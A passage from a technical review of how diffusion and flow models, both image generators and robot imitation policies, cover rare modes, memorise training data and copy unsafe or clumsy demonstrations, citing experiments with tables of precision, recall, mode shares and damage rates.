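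*The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that the order in which diffusion models learned and later memorised classes depended mainly on the variance within each class, with more varied classes coming first. A class's share of the data played a secondary role. A model might therefore learn a rare behaviour that takes many forms before an equally rare one that varies little.

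Rainfall offers a cleaner test of rates because it has a natural scale. *Flow Matching for Convective-Scale Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) compared two generators with the output of a detailed climate simulation. Both matched the frequency of light and moderate rain. The flow model produced heavy rain far less often than the simulation did, while the other generator, CPMGEM, matched the simulation far into the tail. An engineer could not have used their accuracy on ordinary rain to decide which model to trust on floods.

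One reason for such a shortfall is that most generators turn bell-curve noise into data through a function of limited steepness. If the output can move at most 10 units for each unit of noise, an output 60 units from the centre requires noise at least six standard deviations out, which occurs about twice in a billion draws. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) argues that standard architectures therefore cannot reproduce heavy tails, such as those of financial losses. It proposes training on the logarithm of the data and converting the samples back. The limit applies to extreme magnitudes, so a rare mode close to the common ones, like the walkway in the cart example, doesn't require such unusual noise.

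### Copying individual images

A generator can also reproduce a rare image by memorising it. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the training time needed to generate good images stays constant as the dataset grows, while the time until memorisation increases in proportion to the dataset's size. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), this largely explains why models trained on very large datasets seldom copy, though larger models start copying sooner. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes models that copy training images in some regions of the data while still producing new ones in others, depending on how well the data cover each region.

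As a diffusion model begins to memorise its training data, it can temporarily produce rare features less often. In the synthetic experiments of *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, the frequencies of features in the model's output first moved towards those in the data. When the model began to copy training examples, the frequencies moved away again, and it produced common features too often and rare ones too seldom. A model trained on 10,000 CelebA faces went through a similar phase, which lasted longer in a network with 63 million parameters than in one with 109 million. In the synthetic experiments, stopping training when the loss on unseen data began to rise generally avoided the problem. Further training can therefore lower the training loss while making the rates of rare features less accurate.

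### Guidance trades variety for quality

In classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = γ × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − γ) × (prediction without prompt)

A γ of 1 means no guidance. *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of guidance on SiT, a flow model trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet.

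| SiT setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Guidance using a smaller model's prediction | 78.1% | 62.2% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| After Peng and colleagues' extra training, with guidance | 73.0% | 67.4% |

In the extra training, the network makes eight predictions for each noisy image and only the closest one is corrected, so the predictions no longer have to average several possible answers. The trade-off therefore depends partly on design. But better results on the usual scores do not guarantee better coverage. Peng and colleagues also compared SiT with a newer model, RAEv2, which had a much better combined score for distance from real images (3.9 against SiT's 15.8, where lower is better) but lower recall (62.1% against 67.7%).

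Two papers examine why guidance removes modes. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) divides sampling into stages. Early on, guidance pulls images towards the average and suppresses weaker modes, and later it reduces the variety within each mode. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solve a simplified case exactly, representing the prompted images as several bell curves and the unprompted ones as a single bell curve at their centre. In this case, guidance pushes the modes apart and shifts probability towards the image that the sampler would reach from zero noise.

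For two well-separated modes in one dimension, their solution implies that a mode's share changes from *r* to Φ(√γ × Φ⁻¹(*r*)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. An even split stays even, but a 2% mode falls to 0.18% at γ = 2 and to 0.002% at γ = 4.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose results split almost evenly between two modes, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, the mode they had predicted would grow became more common, but the other still appeared even at high settings. These prompts did not test rare modes, which would vanish after a smaller drop.

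### Stereotypes in the data and the output

The clearest measurements of socially harmful content concern stereotypes, where image generators often exaggerate the majority pattern in their training data. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a case in which women made up about 10% of the results for the prompt "engineer", compared with 25% in the training set.

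Comparing an image generator's output with its training data requires choosing the right part of that data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Seshadri and co-authors on Stable Diffusion, which traced much of the apparent bias amplification to a mismatch between detailed training captions and short, gender-neutral test prompts. Some amplification remained after they accounted for the mismatch. Something rare in the whole training set may be more common among images whose captions resemble the prompt, and the rate among those images is the relevant one.

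Roos and colleagues found that the same trained model can produce rare cases more or less often than they occur in its training data, depending on the number of sampling steps. They trained a model on images of digits, 90% of which had a background colour matched to the digit. The model produced the matching colour less than 90% of the time with few steps and more than 90% of the time with many. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of images that did not show the stereotypical gender ranged from 1.3% to 5.1%, depending on the number of steps.

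A stereotype appears in most of the training images for its prompt, so the same tendency that amplifies it should suppress a harm that is rare for its prompt, such as a gory picture in response to an innocent request. This is an inference from who appears in the pictures, and testing it would require comparing the rates of violent or sexual images in the training data and the output.

### Training on generated images

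Losses can accumulate when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. Shumailov and co-authors reported in 2024 that models trained this way lose the tails of the original distribution, an effect called model collapse. Chance alone can cause it. If one round's samples happen to include no images of a rare kind, a model trained only on those samples has no examples to learn that kind from.

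Guidance also shrinks rare modes with each round. Even if each new model copied its predecessor's output perfectly, a 2% mode would fall to 0.18% after one round at γ = 2 and to 0.002% after two, according to the formula above.

Later experiments often add each round's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, so the original rare examples remain available. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) tested this on handwritten digits and found that even modest guidance made the images within each class nearly identical after a few rounds. Selecting the training images more carefully preserved much more variety.

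## Do diffusion and flow policies for robots keep all the behaviours they were shown?

Diffusion and flow policies often fail to reproduce some behaviours in their demonstrations, even though the same methods improved coverage in image generators. Some drop a behaviour that made up half of the data. Others memorise one action for each recorded observation, so they reproduce a behaviour only in situations close to those in which it was demonstrated. Regression policies can memorise in the same way, which weakens the case that more expressive policies are more likely to reproduce rare behaviour.

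### The original claim

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) tested diffusion policies on 15 robot manipulation tasks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% in success rate over the best earlier methods. It described the ability to represent several modes as a key advantage of the method.

Chi and colleagues' clearest example came from Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From one position, the robot could go around the block on the left or the right. The diffusion policy chose each side about equally often and stayed on that side for the rest of the run. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third kept switching between them. They credit the diffusion policy's consistency to predicting a whole sequence of actions at once. A policy that samples each action separately may draw one action from the left route and the next from the right.

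Modes can also differ in the order of subtasks. In a simulated kitchen, people completed four tasks per demonstration in whatever order they liked. Diffusion policies handled at least four objects in 96% to 99% of runs, compared with 44% for the best older method. But a policy that always used the same order could score as high, so the scores are only indirect evidence about modes.

### Regression with the same networks

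Pan and colleagues suspected that regression policies had performed worse because of their older networks, rather than because they couldn't represent several ways of doing a task (modes). When they gave regression policies the same modern networks as flow policies on 28 benchmarks, the flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful. Those tasks, such as inserting one part into another, required high precision. Push-T, the standard example of a task with several modes, showed no substantial gap.

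They then looked for the modes directly by drawing many actions from a flow policy for the same observation in ambiguous situations, such as when the robot was on the T-shaped block's axis of symmetry. The actions formed a single cluster each time, and on Push-T every path went to the same side.

They also compared three ways of running a trained flow policy: starting from zero noise, starting from random noise as usual, and averaging the actions from 64 random noise values. If the actions fell into separate modes, the average would often land between them, as it does for the cart, and success would drop sharply.

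| Task | Zero noise | Random noise | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang (precise insertion) | 78% | 80% | 76% |

Averaging cost only two to four percentage points compared with random noise.

To remove the variety from the data, Pan and colleagues ran a flow policy with zero noise, recorded its runs as new demonstrations, and trained both kinds of policy on them. Flow still did better, with 72% success against 64%, but its lead was 8 points, down from 20 on the original human demonstrations (78% against 58%). This suggests that variety in the human data may account for part of flow's advantage. Pan and colleagues accept that some hidden variety may remain in the new data but argue that it cannot explain the whole gap.

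Their explanation is that flow policies refine each action over several steps, with a training target at every step and noise added during training. They built a policy with only two such steps, which learns averages and uses no noise when it acts, and it performed about as well as flow policies.

These tests could easily miss a rare mode. If a policy sent the cart to +1 m in 98% of samples and onto the walkway at +3 m in 2%, the average would be 1.04 m. The cart would pass safely, and the comparison would not reveal the walkway mode.

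### Observations that never repeat

Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data. Observations have so many dimensions that a few hundred demonstrations seldom include two similar observations followed by conflicting actions.

Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They sampled 1,000 states from each dataset, found similar states in other demonstrations, and estimated how many separate clusters the actions that followed formed. On five common simulated benchmarks, including Push-T and the kitchen, the average was between 1.0 and 1.2 clusters per state. According to *ODE Policy* (2026), clearly distinct actions for the same observation occur in only a small part of robot tasks.

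Where such modes do exist, averaging them can still be harmful. Datres and colleagues had a surgical robot grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen while avoiding a delicate region, with a safe place to grasp on either side. The 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. The regression policy averaged them and failed in all 20 trials. Another policy, which had learned to use only one side, succeeded in 85% of trials.

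Sparse data can also let a regression policy produce varied behaviour, because slightly different observations can lead it to different recorded behaviours. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times in the kitchen and counted the orders in which it completed the tasks. Regression policies produced about as much variety as flow policies, and holding the flow policies' noise fixed made little difference to their variety.

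In the cart example, the regression policy averaged its demonstrations because they all began from the same observation. But if each recording has its own distinguishable camera image, a regression network with enough capacity could learn to pass at −1 m after one image and enter the walkway after another.

### Losing half of a balanced dataset

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that diffusion policies can lose a behaviour even when it is as common as the alternative. They started the T-shaped block half a turn from its target, so a policy could rotate it clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image, so the two directions were equally common.

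They trained ten policies that differed only in their random seed and ran each one 50 times. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its more common direction. Eight of the ten policies never went the other way, and the remaining two did so in a total of 12 of the 500 runs. Some policies went mostly clockwise and others mostly anticlockwise, so the task itself did not favour either direction.

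This conflicts with the even split that Chi and colleagues showed on the same task. Training time may partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that their policies became more one-sided as training went on, and Chi and colleagues took their example from the best-performing checkpoint, which may not have been the last.

To test whether the sampler or the network caused the problem, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an exact denoiser. This is the weighted average described earlier, here taken over expert actions recorded for the same observation. They started both from the same 256 noise values. The exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different recorded action sequences, split about evenly between the two directions, while the trained policies' outputs matched only 2.6 on average. Both used the same sampler, so the problem was in what the network had learned.

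### How a denoiser loses a mode

A version of the cart with no walkway mode shows how this can happen. Half of the demonstrators pass at −1 m and half at +1 m. Given a noisy position *x*, the best estimate of the clean position is

tanh(√ᾱ × *x* / (1 − ᾱ))

where ᾱ again runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). This is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. With a lot of noise (√ᾱ of 0.5), noisy positions of −0.3 m and +0.3 m give estimates of −0.20 m and +0.20 m, both near the average of the two modes. With less noise (√ᾱ of 0.9), the same positions give −0.89 m and +0.89 m. The curve gets steeper as the noise falls, which sends some samples left and others right.

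Suppose the network learns a curve that is much too flat and, by chance, is biased slightly to the right. At a noise level where the samples should be separating, it estimates +0.1 m for both positions, so both samples drift to the right. By the time the noise is low enough for the network to distinguish the modes, hardly any samples are left on the left side.

Zhang and colleagues measured this flatness on Push-T by moving the noisy input along the line between the two modes and recording how much the predicted action changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the exact denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 units and the trained network's by 0.24.

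They attribute the flat response to the random pairing of actions with noise in diffusion training. A clockwise push with one noise value added to it can look almost the same as an anticlockwise push with another, so the network receives conflicting targets for nearly identical inputs. They argue that this affects robots more than images because robot actions have fewer dimensions and their modes lie closer together. Small chance differences in training can then bias the network towards one mode, and the robot's own movements can amplify that bias during a run.

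### Matching noise to actions

Their remedy changes only the pairing:

1. Take a batch of recorded action sequences and draw the same number of noise samples.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal matching, to find the pairing with the smallest total distance between actions and noise.
3. Train the network on these pairs as usual.

Similar actions now tend to receive similar noise, so clockwise and anticlockwise pushes come from different regions of the noise, although nobody has labelled them. On Push-T, the change in the network's prediction rose from 0.24 to 1.93 units, which is 45% of the exact denoiser's change. This supports the proposed mechanism, since the network, data and sampler were unchanged.

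Zhang and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks, each with demonstrations split roughly evenly among the modes. The table gives the share of runs in each mode, starting with the mode the standard policy used most.

| Task | Standard policy | With matched noise | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6%, 2.4% | 65.0%, 35.0% | 95% → 95% |
| Stack Blocks | 96.7%, 3.3% | 80.0%, 20.0% | 97% → 97% |
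| Place Bread | 95.6%, 4.4% | 66.7%, 33.3% | 100% → 98% |
| Place Shoe | 37.8%, 37.8%, 24.4%, 0% | 24.9%, 29.7%, 29.4%, 16.0% | 100% → 93% |
| Rotate QR Code | 57.8%, 35.6%, 6.7%, 0% | 44.4%, 17.8%, 26.7%, 11.1% | 87% → 73% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 100% → 90% |

The recovered behaviours were often unreliable. In Rotate QR Code, the behaviour that the standard policy had lost succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 58% to 88% for the other three.

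The results also depend on when matching begins. Zhang and colleagues start it once the policy reaches a task score of 60%, provided every mode still appears in its runs. On Push-T, matching from the start lowered the final score to 90%. Starting at epoch 100 left 77% of runs in the preferred direction, compared with 65% when matching started at epoch 50.

### Policies that kept their modes

Some policies keep all or nearly all of the behaviours they were shown. In *MOSS*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a standard flow policy to steer a point to a goal along any of four routes. In 939 successful runs, it used the routes 20%, 26%, 28% and 26% of the time. The navigation policies of Datres and colleagues also kept nearly all of their routes, and were trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task.

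These tasks have two-dimensional actions, like Push-T, so having few action dimensions cannot fully explain collapse. The distance between the modes, or the number of demonstrations that share a starting point, may matter more. No experiment described here varies these factors separately.

Ma and colleagues also prove that in an ideal flow policy, each mode has its own region of starting noise, and the probability of drawing noise from that region equals the mode's share of the data. A behaviour that makes up 2% of the data would therefore get 2% of the noise draws. A trained flow has errors that blur the boundaries between regions, and a sample can switch modes if the error is larger than its distance from the boundary. Ma and colleagues expect these errors to affect minority behaviours more, because the network is trained on fewer examples of them.

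They trained a policy on 10 demonstrations of one behaviour and 90 of another. Their method gives each labelled behaviour its own region of noise, so a user can request a behaviour by choosing where sampling starts. The policy produced the minority behaviour in over 90% of the runs where it was requested. So a network can learn a behaviour from ten examples among a hundred well enough to produce it on demand. The experiment cannot show how often a standard policy trained on all 100 demonstrations would produce that behaviour unprompted, because its standard flow policy was trained on only the ten minority demonstrations.

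### Policies that replay recordings

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that diffusion policies trained on small datasets work like lookup tables. A typical policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations, so it can easily memorise them. A policy that exactly minimised the training loss would also memorise them.

They trained a robot to grasp a cup, with one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, and then placed the cup between those positions. A policy that had learned the general skill would blend the nearby movements. Instead, the robot closely reproduced one of the four nearest recordings. To measure this, He and colleagues used the score

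1 − (distance from the robot's movement to the closest recording) / (distance between that recording and the second closest)

An exact replay of a recording scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. The robot's scores were close to 1, even when its cameras saw a picture of a cat or a dog. With unfamiliar images, the policy defaulted to one or two of its recordings. He et al. also built a lookup table, which performed about as well on small datasets and used 0.34% of the policy's computing time.

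This experiment had only one demonstration for each cup position, so it could not show what happens when a demonstrator has several options. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question. In ordinary recordings, each observation comes with just one action, so we can't tell from the data whether the demonstrator chooses at random among several actions or always does the same thing in a given situation but reacts to tiny differences between situations.

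They removed this ambiguity with an artificial task. Observations and actions each consisted of 16 numbers, but only the first number of each mattered. The action's first number had to lie in one of four narrow intervals around the observation's first number, *z*, and the demonstrator used each interval equally often. Every dataset had 1,000 observation-action pairs, made up of either 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten actions each, or 10 with a hundred actions each.

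All three policies largely memorised their data. Given an observation from its training set, the one-action policy kept producing the recorded action and left out the other three modes. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly increased the number of modes it found. The hundred-action policy used all four modes about equally.

Chew Chia and colleagues explain this with a simple inequality. They measure the difference between two distributions by the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For any observation,

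|policy error − sampling error| ≤ memorisation error

The policy error is the distance between the policy and the demonstrator. The sampling error is the distance between the recorded actions and the demonstrator, and the memorisation error is the distance between the policy and the recorded actions. A policy that memorises perfectly has no memorisation error, so its policy error equals the sampling error. If the dataset records only one action for an observation where the demonstrator has four modes, that action is a poor sample of them, however many other observations the dataset contains.

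### Why the gap closes with more data

When Chew Chia and colleagues raised the budget to 100,000 pairs, the one-action policy matched the demonstrator about as well as the others. It rarely reproduced a recorded action, and its error was far below the sampling error for a single action. According to the inequality, an error that low is possible only if the policy has stopped memorising. It had learned the four modes by combining information from neighbouring observations.

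Two features of the experiment probably contributed. With a hundred times as many observations, similar observations with different actions lie closer together, so fitting each one separately would require a much steeper function. All the policies also trained for the same number of steps, so the network was trained on each pair about 1.3 million times when there were 1,000 pairs, but only about 13,000 times when there were 100,000. This fits the earlier finding that the time image generators take to start memorising grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

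The number of pairs needed depends on the task. Chew Chia and colleagues also simulated a robot unloading boxes from a truck and trained a policy on 370,000 pairs from ordinary recordings. In one new situation, all ten actions sampled from the policy were attempts at the same grasp. The pairs came from only 2,000 unloading problems, and successive moments of the same run probably add little variety.

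They trained a second policy on a dataset of equal size. To build this dataset, they returned to some of the situations and collected ten actions from the demonstrator in each. In the same new situation, ten samples from the second policy covered three of the four available grasps. Collecting the data this way took about 30 times as much computation. It also requires a demonstrator that can act repeatedly from an identical state, which is practical for planning software in a simulator but much harder for a person driving a car.

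Memorisation also introduces errors. At new observations in the artificial task, the one-action policy trained on 1,000 pairs still gave a single action, but it was often invalid. At 58% of these observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 samples fell in any of the four intervals. In a robot, this would count as harm from imitation error.

### What could happen to a rare harmful mode

The modes in these experiments were all acceptable ways to do a task, and most were common, so any conclusion about rare harmful modes is an inference.

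Suppose 20 of 1,000 demonstrators take the cart onto the walkway for reasons unrelated to the scene, and every recording has a slightly different camera image. The table gives the share of runs that would enter the walkway under three idealised policies.

| Policy | Scene closest to a walkway recording | Any other scene | Across many varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed to a common mode | 0% | 0% | 0% |
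| Memorises one action per image | 100% | 0% | about 2% |
| Matches the demonstrators in every scene | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The memorising policy reproduces the overall rate if new scenes are equally likely to resemble any of the recordings, but its rate within a single scene is too low or too high. An engineer who tested it 1,000 times in one randomly chosen scene would have a 98% chance of seeing no walkway entries. A cart that worked every day in a place resembling one of the 20 recordings would enter the walkway on every run. Testing in many different scenes would therefore be far more informative than repeating one.

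A regression policy that memorised its data would behave the same way. When data is sparse, how often a policy copies harmful behaviour may therefore depend less on whether it is generative than on whether it has the capacity and training time to memorise. More data could lead a memorising policy to match the demonstrators instead, which would spread the walkway entries across scenes without changing their overall rate.

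The fallback behaviour that He and colleagues observed adds a further risk. If a policy responds to unfamiliar images by replaying one recording, and that recording shows harmful behaviour, the behaviour could become common in unfamiliar situations.

Collapse would probably remove a mode that is rare in its context, because the common mode starts with a large advantage. But, like averaging, it could exaggerate a harmful behaviour that is common in a particular situation, such as entering the walkway when a lorry blocks the left side. Matching noise to actions might bring back the safe alternative in that situation, but it might also bring back the walkway entries in scenes without a lorry, because it uses no information about which modes are harmful.

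## What do robot policies learn from flawed or unsafe demonstrations?

Robot policies often copy dangerous behaviour when it completes the task, but random clumsiness affects them less, especially with plenty of data. It is still unclear whether more expressive policies copy more dangerous behaviour than simpler ones. A direct test would train several types of policy on the same demonstrations, a known share of them unsafe, and count how often each policy behaved unsafely. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test, so the evidence comes from experiments that change the data or the type of policy, but not both in a controlled way.

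### Clumsy, failed and dangerous demonstrations

Robotics papers often describe all bad demonstrations as "low-quality" or "suboptimal", which hides important differences. A clumsy demonstration completes the task with hesitation, detours or unsteady movements, as when the driver in the cart example weaves on the way to +1 m. A failed demonstration doesn't complete the task, as when the driver stops in front of the obstacle. A dangerous demonstration damages something or puts someone at risk but may otherwise be quick and successful, as when the driver gets past the obstacle by going smoothly along the walkway.

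A robot policy's success rate is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs for unsafe events, such as contact forces above 200 newtons or pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm. On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded in over 90% of their runs, yet 18% to 28% of each policy's runs were unsafe. On a set of kitchen tasks, success rates in one group of five policies ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%.

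These rates depend on strict thresholds. When Fan and colleagues raised the force limit to 500 newtons, the average share of unsafe runs on LIBERO fell from 22% to 13%. But moderate changes to the thresholds largely preserved the policies' ranking.

Failed runs were unsafe more often than successful ones (58% against 22%), but successes were so much more common that they made up about two thirds of all unsafe runs. If demonstrations follow a similar pattern, discarding only the failures will leave most of the unsafe demonstrations in the training data.

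Counting unsafe runs doesn't show whether the policies copied unsafe behaviour or made errors in imitating safe behaviour. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a safety rule. The demonstrators may have broken it too, or the rule may not suit the task. To separate copied harm from imitation error, we would need to know how often the demonstrators broke the rules.

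### Operators of mixed skill

The best-known test of mixed-quality data is robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar and co-authors released in 2021. It includes remote-control demonstrations from proficient operators and from operators of mixed skill. According to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), robomimic showed that removing the lowest-quality demonstrations from the mixed-skill data can make policies significantly more successful.

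Chi and colleagues trained diffusion policies and an older recurrent policy on both kinds of data. On the harder tasks, both types of policy did worse with mixed-skill data, but the diffusion policies generally still outperformed the recurrent one, so their greater expressiveness was not an overall disadvantage. The comparison measured success, so completing a task roughly would have scored as well as completing it gently.

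Operator skill is also an imperfect predictor of what a policy will learn. *CUPID* (2025) trained diffusion policies on selected subsets of the robomimic data and found that the demonstrations people rated highest did not always produce the most successful policy. For example, a slow demonstration may show how to recover from a mistake that doesn't occur in a polished one.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) argues that diffusion policies learn the overall plan at high noise levels and the details of the movement at low ones. A demonstration with a good plan but shaky execution can therefore still help the policy learn the plan, although simply mixing it in with the good data biases the policy towards shaky movements.

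*AWLS* (2026) isolated the effect of shaky execution in four simulated tasks for a robotic hand. The clean and noisy demonstrations came from the same expert, but the noisy ones had random disturbances added to the expert's actions. As noisy demonstrations replaced clean ones, success fell fastest for the policies trained by cloning alone. Because the expert's strategy was the same throughout, the results concern clumsy execution rather than bad decisions.

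### Small errors in every demonstration

*How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (Foland, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) measures how much clumsiness a diffusion policy learns from its demonstrations. In the simulation, two robot arms lift a box from a table and place it on a shelf. The grippers must stay in the same position relative to each other, or the box may slip or come under strain.

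The operator recorded 200 demonstrations with software that locked the grippers' relative position, so the original data contained almost no error. Foland and colleagues then replayed the demonstrations with gradually drifting random noise to make three flawed versions, all of which still completed the task. They trained 16 policies, one for each combination of four noise levels and four dataset sizes, and measured the error in the gripper positions that each policy commanded. The table gives the policies' average errors in centimetres.

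| Average error in the demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 0.40 cm | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| 1.01 cm | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2.02 cm | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.30 |

The policies in the first row had no flawed demonstrations to copy, so all of their error came from imperfect imitation. The noisiest data raised the error by only 0.08 cm (6.6%) with 200 demonstrations, but by 0.36 cm (26%) with 50. Imperfect imitation therefore caused most of the error, even when every demonstration was flawed.

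A perfectly faithful generative policy would reproduce the demonstrators' unsteadiness. Foland and colleagues conjecture that their diffusion policies instead averaged out the random errors once they had enough data. This conjecture would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that flow policies usually produced a single cluster of actions. If it is right, more data made the policies better at the task without making them more faithful to the demonstrators' flaws.

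The error measure may exaggerate this effect because it compares each commanded position with the grip at the latest observation, not with the original grip. It would therefore hardly detect a slow drift over the whole run, which is what was added to the demonstrations.

Task success was more sensitive to the noise. A policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations kept both grippers on the box more often than one trained on 200 of the noisiest. The lowest level of noise did not hurt performance and may have improved it slightly, perhaps because the policy was trained on a wider range of situations. On real robots, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations completed the task in 73% of runs, with an average position error of 0.81 cm. But the arms can strain the box while carrying it to the shelf, so a completed run can still cause damage.

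These results do not carry over to rare dangerous modes. Random errors cancel out because they fall on either side of the intended path. When a few cart drivers choose to steer onto the walkway, no opposite errors cancel that choice, so a faithful generative policy would still copy it.

### Dangerous demonstrations that earn high rewards

Research on safe imitation provides stronger evidence that policies copy unsafe demonstrations. The aim is to learn a safe policy from recordings that mix safe and unsafe behaviour, and the experiments usually include a plain behaviour clone for comparison.

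*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) used recorded runs of simulated robots on six tasks. In three, walking and swimming robots should move as fast as possible within a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot must move around a course without touching hazards. Each run has a reward for doing the task and a cost for breaking the safety rules.

They built the training data as follows:

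1. Keep only runs with high rewards.
2. Call those in the bottom 25% by cost "preferred" and those in the top 25% "non-preferred".
3. Mix 200 runs of both kinds and remove the labels, rewards and costs.
4. Set aside another 50 high-cost runs as examples of what to avoid.

The plain clone imitated all 200 mixed runs. SafeMIL used the 50 bad examples to estimate which mixed runs were risky, then gave those runs less weight. The table shows the average cost of each kind of demonstration, and then how much each policy's cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs.

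| Task | Low-cost demonstrations | High-cost demonstrations | Clone above reference | SafeMIL above reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (speed limit) | 12 | 325 | 14.7 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 10 | 167 | 89.8 | 10.2 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 16 | 221 | 38.5 | 0.9 |
| Circle (navigation) | 12 | 255 | 83.4 | 39.2 |
| Goal (navigation) | 12 | 88 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Button (navigation) | 12 | 174 | −10.7 | −10.3 |

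The clone had a higher cost than SafeMIL on five tasks and about the same cost on Button. This was hard to tell from the clone's rewards, which ranged from 87% to 170% of the reference policy's, counting a random policy's reward as zero. In the speed-limited tasks, the high-cost demonstrations also earned higher rewards on average, so choosing demonstrations by reward would tend to select the dangerous ones.

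The clone's costs were unevenly spread across runs. On Walker, the worst fifth of its runs exceeded the reference by an average of 61, which implies that the other four fifths exceeded it by only about 3. We would expect this if the clone usually copied the slow runs and occasionally a fast one, but a few large imitation errors could produce the same pattern.

Context may help preserve the dangerous behaviour in the speed-limited tasks. The robot observes its own speed, and situations in which it is already moving too fast appear mainly in the high-cost demonstrations. Speeding could therefore be uncommon across the dataset but normal in those situations, like entering the walkway when a lorry blocks the left side.

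In a second paper, *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) used the same tasks with a more realistic mixture of runs. They kept every high-reward run regardless of cost, so the data also included moderately dangerous runs. The average cost of the mixed runs ranged from 39 on Goal to 130 on Circle. The clone again had high rewards and a high cost, while their safer method reduced the cost and kept the rewards competitive. On Walker, however, most of the methods they compared had a low cost, so mixed data doesn't always lead to dangerous behaviour.

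*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to isolating copied harm because it varied which recordings the clones imitated. It trained clones on all the data, on safe runs only, on high-cost runs only, and on two other selections. Only the clone trained solely on safe runs was safe on every task, which is good evidence that much of the danger came from the recordings.

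Diffusion policies can also pick up unsafe routes. In *RAIL* (2024), a diffusion policy learned to cross a maze from recordings that included routes through areas the researchers later declared obstacles. The policy solved the maze but collided with the obstacles. Because the researchers set up this conflict on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often a diffusion policy would reproduce unsafe routes from ordinary data.

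None of these experiments shows whether more faithful imitators reproduce rare harmful behaviours. High-cost runs were a deliberate and probably large part of the data. Burnwal and colleagues do not report the share of these runs in the *SafeMIL* mixture, so we can't tell whether the clone was dangerous more or less often than its demonstrators. They also used the same small network for all the policies, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of expressiveness.

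### Damage in household tasks

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, a simulator that measures damage. Each object starts with a health score of 100, which falls when it suffers excessive force, heat, cold or contact with water. For force, the loss at each time step is

damage = sensitivity × max(load − safe load, 0)

An object loses health only when the load on it exceeds a threshold, which is lower for a wineglass than for a bag of flour. A run counts as safe if it completes the task and every object's health stays above 95.

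Balaji and colleagues had people control a simulated robot in five tasks, including wiping a countertop, lifting an egg and pouring water near a laptop. In half of the demonstrations, the screen showed the objects' health. The researchers then trained flow policies on different selections of the data and ran each one 30 times per task. The countertop policy trained on all the demonstrations completed the task every time, but safely in only 35% of runs.

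They also removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95 and retrained the policies. This is the deletion test described earlier, which separates copied harm from imitation error. Safe completion rose substantially across the five tasks, which suggests the policies had copied much of the damage from the demonstrations. In the shelving task, the filtered policy more often moved the cereal box towards a part of the shelf without fragile objects.

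Two of the tasks also worked on a real robot arm. The table combines 20 runs for each set of demonstrations.

| Training demonstrations | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without the health display | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Both kinds, with damaging ones removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

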